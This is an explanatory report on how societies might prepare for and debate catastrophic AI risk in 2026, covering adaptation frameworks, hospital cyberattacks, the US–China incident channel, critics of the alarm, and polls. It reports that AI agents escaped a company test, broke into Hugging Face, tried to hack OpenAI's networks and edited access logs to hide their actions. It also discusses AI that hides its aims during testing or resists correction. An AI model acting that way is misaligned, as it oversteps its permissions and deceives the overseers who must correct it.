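Public information can be quick and cheap. In 2018 and again in 2024, Sweden sent every household a booklet on what to do in a crisis or war. But a booklet helps only people who believe it. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the research institute RAND ran seven two-hour games in which players, some of them former federal officials, acted as the US government. In the scenario, China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players concluded that the propaganda didn't have to be convincing, and that it worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. RAND therefore recommends retraining, AI literacy and credible safety commitments from companies as matters of national security. Games like these show how informed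 people reason about an invented crisis, which is useful for finding gaps, but they don't measure how likely the crisis is.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

The best-known framework for choosing among such measures is an early one, from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes between changing the AI, or who can get it, and changing everything around it. A company does the first when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or releases it only to selected customers. The second, called adaptation, means reducing the harm from AI that people already have. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

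Bernardi and colleagues think society needs to adapt more because AI becomes harder to control as a given level of ability gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If prices keep falling, regulators who want to restrict a certain ability will have to monitor smaller and smaller organisations, and eventually perhaps private citizens. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and thieves can steal unreleased models. This argument is strongest for abilities that were new a few years ago. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules aimed at the leading developers may stay workable for longer.

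They describe harm as a chain. Someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can break the chain at the last three links:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely.
- Defence makes a dangerous use less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

To find the right measures, society has to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this. The process can be slow, since governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

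### An AI-run attack on a hospital network

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, lock its records and demand money. Something close to this has already happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* (2026) describes a September attack on a group of British schools. Security researchers attributed the attack partly to a person and partly to what looked like an AI agent.

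Governments can make the attempt less likely by cooperating to prosecute such criminals, and companies that rent out computing power can help by turning away suspicious customers. But there may be no criminal to deter. If the agent has escaped from a company's own test, as in July, the threat of punishment can only help beforehand, by making the company more careful about its tests.

The hospital can protect itself by installing security updates quickly, requiring a second proof of identity for remote log-ins, and separating the booking system from the machines that monitor patients. It can also use AI to find its weak points before attackers do. El Español's *Los ciberataques crecen un 24% en lo que va de año* (2026) reports that the insurance broker Willis attributes 46% of incidents to attackers who got in through flaws in remote-access systems or firewalls. Software makers can often fix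 such flaws in days, but hospitals update slowly because some of their equipment is old and staff can't switch it off while a patient depends on it.

A hospital has to keep treating people even if a cyberattack succeeds. On 26 October 2026, hackers attacked the University of New Mexico's hospitals, which include the state's only top-level trauma centre. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026) gives a timeline of the response, though it doesn't mention any use of AI. Staff learned of the breach at around 11:30 a.m., and about 40 minutes later administrators told them to shut down and unplug their computers. At 2:30 p.m. the university announced that ambulances were going to other hospitals and that its clinics had cancelled the day's appointments. Later that day all its hospitals were open, and the clinics expected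 to resume work the next morning. Other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe helped care for patients.

Recovery isn't always this fast. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that doctors at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe postponed surgery, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper after a suspected ransomware attack in November. Hospitals have to practise working on paper, because it works only if the staff still know how to run a ward that way.

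A formula shows how the three kinds of measure combine:

*expected harm = attempted attacks × share that succeed × damage per success*

Suppose that a region's hospitals face 100 attempts a year, that 10% succeed, and that each success disrupts care for ten days. The hospitals lose 100 days of normal care. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the length of each disruption, the loss falls to 50 × 5% × 5 = 12.5 days. These figures are invented, but they show why several mediocre measures can be more effective than one good one. AI could easily cancel the gain. If cheap agents then made attempts ten times as common, the hospitals would lose 125 days, more than the 100 they lost before taking any measures.

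The formula leaves out how many hospitals are attacked at once, which may matter more than the number of attacks. Albuquerque's other hospitals could take ambulances because they were still working. One person can attack a few hospitals at a time, but many copies of an agent could attack every hospital in a state on the same afternoon, leaving nowhere to send patients. A Microsoft outage in November caused a milder disruption across many hospitals at once, without any attacker. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) reports that hundreds of British hospitals and GP surgeries couldn't confirm appointments or access patient information. Backups therefore need to run on different software from the systems they replace, and regions need to rehearse for the loss of several hospitals at once.

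After the attack, the three-step cycle starts again. The hospital reports what happened, others check whether they have the same weakness, and everyone tests the repair. FedScoop's opinion article *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which this could easily go wrong in a way that a check of the hospital's software wouldn't find. An analyst spots the intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the manager who could approve it first wants to know what would stop working.

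The framework works much less well for loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version, in which companies, ministries and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better. They suggest limits on automation, human approval for high-stakes decisions and, as a remedy, agencies that remove harmful AI decision-makers much as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements. But such an agency needs the power to overrule the AI, which people who have lost control no longer have. Avoidance and defence still make sense here, but a remedy is possible only if the loss of control is partial.

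### Plans, exercises and money in late 2026

The United States has had a plan for major cyberattacks since 2016. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments on it until February 2025. In late November 2026, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek summary of a *Newsweek* report, still called it a draft. Officials would use it to grade an incident from level zero, "White", to level five, "Black", which means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. Because the levels are based on damage, regardless of who caused it, officials could apply them to an attack by an AI agent without settling whether anyone had ordered it.

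In June 2024, CISA also ran the first federal exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, participants spent four hours practising how to share information and work together after an attack on a system that used AI. A guide to such cooperation followed in January 2025. The exercise gave participants practice, but it was a discussion of one invented case, held two years before hundreds of agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

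Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also been working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report from October, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the company does not treat such scenarios as inevitable. Many people in the industry told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months. The planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, whose reaction the companies hope to influence. It prepares for the political consequences of such an event and would do little to help people who lost essential services.

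Hospitals have more practical experience than either group because they have been attacked more often. The National cited a US count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. Ras Al Khaimah Hospital in the United Arab Emirates regularly runs recovery drills, keeps duplicates of critical systems, and has emergency generators that start automatically. Its managers could fund these measures without believing anything about superintelligence.

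Insurers have begun to adapt too. Carolina Daantje, who runs the cyber-risk business at Willis, said that 40% of the relevant policy terms had required a person to be behind an attack, and that cover now has to include attacks that AI carries out by itself. Such cover is a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it pays for repairs and lost income. It can also encourage defence if insurers charge careless hospitals more.

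Some programmes are explicitly about "resilience". Microsoft and OpenAI started a Societal Resilience Fund in May 2024 with $2 million for AI education and for ways of tracing where media came from. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. The commitment does not mean that working defences exist yet, and the foundation has an obvious interest in which dangers count as manageable because it holds a large share of an AI company.

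Public research money has produced at least one defence that people can test. The US defence research agency DARPA held a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Defenders can use such tools today, although attackers have also gained much better AI since then.

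The most common problem is that nobody knows how well these measures would work together. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience to advanced AI by deciding which capacities matter and choosing countable indicators of them. This would at least let governments compare resilience from year to year. The history of pandemic planning shows that such measurement would not replace a drill.

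### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a direct channel between the two governments for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely, except that the American one is about "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one about "AI".

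Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) noted that the White House had not specified who would run the channel, how it would operate or which incidents would call for its use. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports three specialists' views on which incidents it might handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an obvious trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious harm, such as an accidental AI-run attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

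The channel could help if an American company's agent shut down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and an American official could tell them that nobody had ordered it, what the agent was and how to stop it. The American official would need to know this first. Triolo points out that both governments first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead, American officials would have had nothing to tell China through the channel until OpenAI traced the attack to itself.

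The Chinese side would also have to believe the message. A state that had launched a deliberate attack could call it an accident, so the officials who use the channel need to offer some evidence. Evidence about an AI system may be a trade or military secret. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tension is high, but that its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

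As of 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent returned with the agreement on humans in military decisions, but AsiaOne's account of his remarks contains nothing about whether anyone could use the channel yet. The channel therefore counts as a measure that has been announced but not yet tested.

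Two months isn't a long delay. Washington and Moscow took 71 days to get a hotline working after agreeing to it in June 1963, and the same interval from 25 September would end on 5 December 2026. Operators at both ends then exchanged test messages every hour, so they knew the line worked long before their leaders needed it. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, a September article by Steve Kelly and two colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar case for practice. The two countries have had trouble talking. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China declined.

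### The year 2000 problem and pandemic planning

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing them before the end of 1999. Very little went wrong. One exception was a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

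People still argue about whether the money was well spent. Italy and South Korea did less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But they also benefited from corrected software from American and other suppliers, and some of their systems depended less on computers. Successful preparation always leaves doubt about how much of it was needed, so anyone who spends money on AI resilience should expect the same.

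The comparison with the Y2K bug is encouraging because the whole world met a technical deadline. But nobody has a date for superintelligence. Y2K programmers also knew what the fault was and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. There is no equivalent way to test what a superintelligent system will do, and such a system might behave differently because it was being tested.

Pandemic planning is a closer comparison, since planners didn't know when the next pandemic would come or which disease would cause it. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. It showed that the country couldn't cope with one, particularly in social care, and produced 22 recommendations. The public inquiry into Covid-19 later heard that only eight were complete in June 2020, three months after the first lockdown began.

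The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for their ability to handle an epidemic, but both then had high Covid-19 death rates for rich countries. The index could count laboratories, laws and plans more easily than it could measure whether leaders would follow advice or citizens would trust their leaders. A resilience index for AI could have the same weakness.

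Some of the earlier preparation did help. Scientists hadn't predicted Covid-19, but they had worked for years on vaccines against related coronaviruses and on new ways to make vaccines, so they could design candidates within days of seeing the virus's genetic code. This supports developing general tools over writing detailed plans for a specific threat, as Britain had done for influenza.

Planners can study past pandemics and estimate how often they occur. They can also assume that most people will survive and that the virus has no plan of its own. Both assumptions hold for an attack on a hospital network by today's AI agents, provided that people can still switch the agents off. Neither would be safe with a superintelligence that resisted correction, and it might have learned from published emergency plans.

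## The view that the alarm is exaggerated

Critics call the alarm exaggerated for different reasons. Some expect AI to change the world too gradually for a sudden catastrophe. Others say that talk of extinction helps companies sell AI, that a few rich donors have paid for it, or that it leads to harmful laws. Only the claim about speed is directly about how dangerous AI is. A warning can be true even if companies profit from it, donors pay for it, or legislators respond to it with a harmful law. The criticisms also don't fit together very well. Much of the industry fights the fear of AI, which is odd if that fear helps companies sell AI.

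### Slow diffusion and ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against the alarm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had far-reaching effects. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it, getting people to use those products, and reorganising firms and laws around them. A laboratory breakthrough, they argue, speeds up only the inventing. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

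Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

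*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that its thesis doesn't require AI progress to stall. It argues that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have time to adapt even if laboratories move fast. This makes its view easier to defend than the older sceptical claim that chatbots would soon stop improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic about control. They focus on how much power people give an AI system, which people can limit with audits, automatic cut-offs and the security rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible robbed the shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI that hides its aims during tests is a harder case, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an engineering problem, because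 developers can examine the system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More observation probably wouldn't settle a 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that a speculative risk is small. If astronomers needed ten years to measure an asteroid that might arrive in five, people would want to start working on a way to deflect it.

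*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI looks normal for the economy and abnormal for safety. In May 2026, average economic growth and US unemployment below 5% were consistent with the view that AI's effects arrive slowly.

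Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They pointed out that they had never applied their argument about jobs to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The damage from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Slow adoption is part of the problem, since a hospital that takes years to adopt new software also takes years to improve its defences.

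The July attack on Hugging Face is the 2026 event hardest to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents did their damage during a company's own test, and no customer had deployed them. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* adds that the agents tried to hack OpenAI's internal networks and edited access logs to hide their actions. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that tighter ordinary security would have contained the agents, and that people stopped the agents once they noticed. But their optimism relies on companies having the motive and skill to use ordinary controls, and one of the richest AI companies failed to use them.

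They also made predictions by which their view could be judged. They wrote that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test on their terms. They discount experiments in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. An AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would therefore not refute them, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

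The greatest threat to the thesis is AI that improves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar exception for any sudden break of that kind. When Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research work, Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is different from automating the whole research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the parts of the work that nobody can specify well enough to delegate.

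In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues' historical estimates suggest that this feedback might already be strong enough if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. Naam also argued that progress had not yet sped up. METR's November findings about Anthropic weaken that argument, although they rest on private data and a good deal of guesswork, as *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) observes that each main claim about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a sceptic can accept the direction and still doubt the dates.

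Narayanan and Kapoor agree on much with people who want societies to prepare. They favour resilience, including checks on DNA orders, AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and legal protection for safety researchers. They were also working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters. Narayanan says it would be better to regulate AI research that runs without people than to limit computing power, which brings him fairly close to the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

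Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with those campaigners over measures that restrict who can have advanced AI. If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people who use it to gain money and power, and making it widely available helps to prevent that. If a superintelligence could escape control, wide availability might be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this conflict is inescapable and that a compromise is unlikely to work.

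### Extinction as advertising

Emily Bender objects to *The AI Doc* on the grounds that people who fear AI and people who sell it share an exaggerated view of what it can do. The same argument is central to *The AI Con* (2025), her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Warning that a program might take over the world also promotes it to investors as astonishingly powerful. Bender and Hanna think that current chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, and that readers should ask what a given system automates, who profits and who is harmed.

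Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others. In 2023 she, Bender and two co-authors responded to the letter asking for a six-month pause. They wrote that the harm comes from companies that exploit workers, take other people's work as training data and concentrate power. They said that talk of what a future machine might do shifts attention away from the people making these decisions now.

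Other sceptical books add detail to this argument by describing problems that don't depend on AI becoming any more capable. *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by Narayanan and Kapoor, is about products that don't do what sellers claim, such as software that supposedly predicts who will commit a crime. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes low-paid workers in Kenya who read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it.

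Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies have found another way to avoid regulation, by talking constantly about future risks.

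The best reply to the charge that the fear is a sales trick is that it is older than the products. Good and Vinge weren't selling chatbots, and Yudkowsky warned about AI for years before anyone could buy one. The resignations of Hinton and Coxon are also hard to explain as marketing. Salon (2024) published a related complaint that the people who feared AGI did more than anyone to start the race, because they popularised the idea, funded the early companies and in some cases founded them. If that is true, the history is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to spread the warning further, but it also means many of these people probably meant what they said.

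In 2026, the warnings had some downsides for companies, which suggests that the companies weren't seeking only publicity. OpenAI paused training its most capable models. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump accused him of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*.

But some statements still read like both a warning and a boast. In November, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that he wanted the whole industry to act differently, and that members of Congress responded by demanding a pause and a ban. Meta is also trying to build such systems, so its next actions will be better evidence of Wang's sincerity than his statements.

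The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms needs its own evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in a survey experiment that reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about present harms. But legislators and regulators have limited time, even if the public can worry about both. A committee that spends three months on a superintelligence bill can't spend that time on software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits, unless one law deals with both.

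### The funding network

In a Techdirt review of the "AI panic" of 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, calculated that organisations linked to effective altruism had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the main grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. She left out grants for work on jobs, privacy, fairness and other present concerns.

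Her argument matters most as a point about whether experts reached their views independently. Suppose that ten experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that someone with no opinion hears all ten say yes. If they reached their views separately, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If nine repeat the tenth, the odds are 7 to 3. For institutes that share a donor, friends and a reading list, the odds are somewhere in between, and a newspaper reader can't tell where. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* therefore asks journalists to say when a debate is shaped by effective altruists or by the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.

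Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, applies a similar standard to Daniel Roher's documentary, which Bender disliked. She objects that the film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write some, but that has little bearing on his argument, and Hinton and Bengio share much of his worry.

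David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, took the argument much further in November 2025. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research to claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). But a list of who gave grants to whom can't show that people would otherwise have trusted AI, and many had more personal reasons for distrust, such as concerns about their jobs and privacy.

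Money for research on a danger also says little about whether the danger is real. Half a billion dollars over about ten years is $50 million a year, and before ChatGPT hardly anyone else wanted to pay for this work. The claim about consensus is easier to check. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5%. So most AI researchers don't expect catastrophe, but the worry isn't confined to a small circle either. (AI Impacts has received money from the same donors, which Weiss-Blatt's readers would want to know.)

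The events of 2026 support both sides. Many of the loudest warnings came from people at Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another leading donor to AI safety, were early investors in the company. These ties are relevant when Anthropic asks for regulation, although it says it wants more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. But over 1,300 employees of several competing companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", and people far outside effective altruism, such as Steve Bannon, now share the fears.

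### Bad law and the race with China

Some critics of AI regulation argue that legislatures acting out of fear would certainly do harm while guarding against an imaginary danger. Researchers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that existing laws already cover many of the harms people fear from AI, and that broad new rules would hold back useful products and protect the large companies that can afford to comply. Industry groups objected to California's SB 1047 on similar grounds, and Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt universities and small developers.

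Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful version of this view in their reply to Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

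People who think the alarm is exaggerated doubt that controls like those on nuclear weapons would work for AI. Enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the basic methods for building AI are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license releases, supervise research, and tighten the rules as AI got cheaper. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train a model, the controls would fail all at once, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

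Supporters of a halt can answer that large clusters of advanced chips are a physical bottleneck, which Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty is meant to control. Even a few months' delay can help a lot if software makers use it to fix the flaws that a new model is about to expose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a delay is useful for testing before release, so the disagreement is about how far governments would go afterwards.

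Donald Trump put the case more crudely. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet* quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and predicting that people would soon learn that the critics worked for others who didn't have America's interests at heart. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that this made the safety debate starkly personal.

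A hoax is a deliberate deception, and Trump offered no evidence that Hinton, Amodei or the others disbelieve their own warnings. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage that day and told him that such predictions were "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race". Even if he is right, that is a reason to dislike the predictions, not to think them false. Even *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), published on the conservative site PJ Media, called the hoax label unhelpful. It says that nearly 4,000 people died on the Mississippi's waterways between 1810 and 1840, many of them when steamboat boilers exploded, and that a safety law of 1852 helped to reduce accidents. The United States was able to learn from these accidents because no single explosion could sink every boat.

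The argument about China is stronger. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese companies could catch up, and a slowdown that only changed who reached superintelligence first would protect nobody. "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort for this reason. Trump said that Xi had just announced China would do nothing to hinder AI. But NDTV points out that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned the day before that AI endangered China's security. Chen was worried about hacking and foreign interference, so his warning doesn't show that he believes AI could cause human extinction.

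Eleven days after the "hoax" posts, the White House announced its AI incident channel with China, and on 29 September Trump signed an accord in which technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Neither commits anyone to slow down, but they show that the two governments can discuss AI accidents while continuing to compete, and that Trump was willing to back some safety measures beyond relying on his own intelligence.

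### Harm from the alarm itself

Any distress the warnings cause is harm with no benefit if they are false, and may be a reason to deliver them differently even if they are true. Established outlets have described a few cases of people changing their lives because of the warnings, but these are too few to show how common such changes are.

Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around, though he spends his working life trying to prevent that outcome. The same summer, *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Both acted on their fear, but reporters are less likely to find people who respond by giving up, because those people are less likely to join such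 organisations. If the forecasts turn out to be wrong, people who went without a pension or a degree because of them will still be worse off.

Threats are more serious. In November 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an apparent threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group separate from PauseAI. The company said it had information that he was interested in physically harming its staff. Someone who believes that a few hundred engineers are about to kill everyone could come to see violence as self-defence. This risk is a reason not to call employees murderers, and to say clearly that attacks are wrong and wouldn't stop other companies from continuing, but it isn't evidence about whether the engineers are building something dangerous.

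## What people say when pollsters ask

Polls suggest that many more people agree with the warnings than act on them by, for example, giving up a pension or a degree. In autumn 2026, the share of Americans who told pollsters that AI might end humanity ranged from a third to nearly three quarters across polls. Most of that difference comes from how pollsters worded the questions and which answers the headline figures included.

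### Three polls on the end of humanity

Three national polls asked about this within about a month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers the *Politico* poll, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers the ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll. The Pulse of NH reprints the ABC article under the same title, with details of the method.

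| Poll | Who answered | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" (63% together) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | US adults, by telephone | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned (73% together) |
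| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults, from a randomly recruited panel | How great is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% "high risk" |

The polls' results are much closer if we count only the strongest answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned. In the Politico poll, 37% called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, and in the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk. The headline figures of 73% and 63% also include people who chose a milder answer, while the 33% does not. The scales differ, so some of this agreement may be luck, but all three results are consistent with about a third of Americans being seriously alarmed.

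Respondents to the ABC poll also rated other dangers, and extinction ranked last among those reported. 73% rated hacking of secure computer systems a high risk, 65% the loss of many jobs, 62% people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% growing inequality. People who rate several dangers can compare them and save "high" for the ones that seem most likely, which they can't do when asked only about human survival.

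People are also much more likely to say they are "concerned" about AI when an interviewer suggests the word than when they choose from a list of feelings. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. About ten days later, YouGov (2026) let people select any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list. Only 47% selected "concerned", fewer than the 54% who selected "cautious".

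### From 4% to 54% in a month

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. In a Quinnipiac poll a month later, 54% said AI would threaten humanity rather than help it. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) also reports that about six in ten Americans called AI a threat to humanity in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the week before.

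Opinion can't have moved that far in a month. The Rethink question allowed only one answer, so people who feared AI a great deal but feared nuclear war slightly more weren't counted. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between threat and help, and they could say "threaten" while thinking of unemployment. More than 4% of people therefore took the risk seriously, but fewer than 54% expected extinction.

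Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink found that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty. YouGov's poll that month set no time limit, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. None of the reports on the three polls from autumn 2026 mentions a time limit, so some of the worried respondents may have been thinking of a danger several generations away.

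Even the way a poll describes AI can change the result. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. When Rethink asked a similar question about artificial intelligence a few months later, 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink also offered more answer options, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

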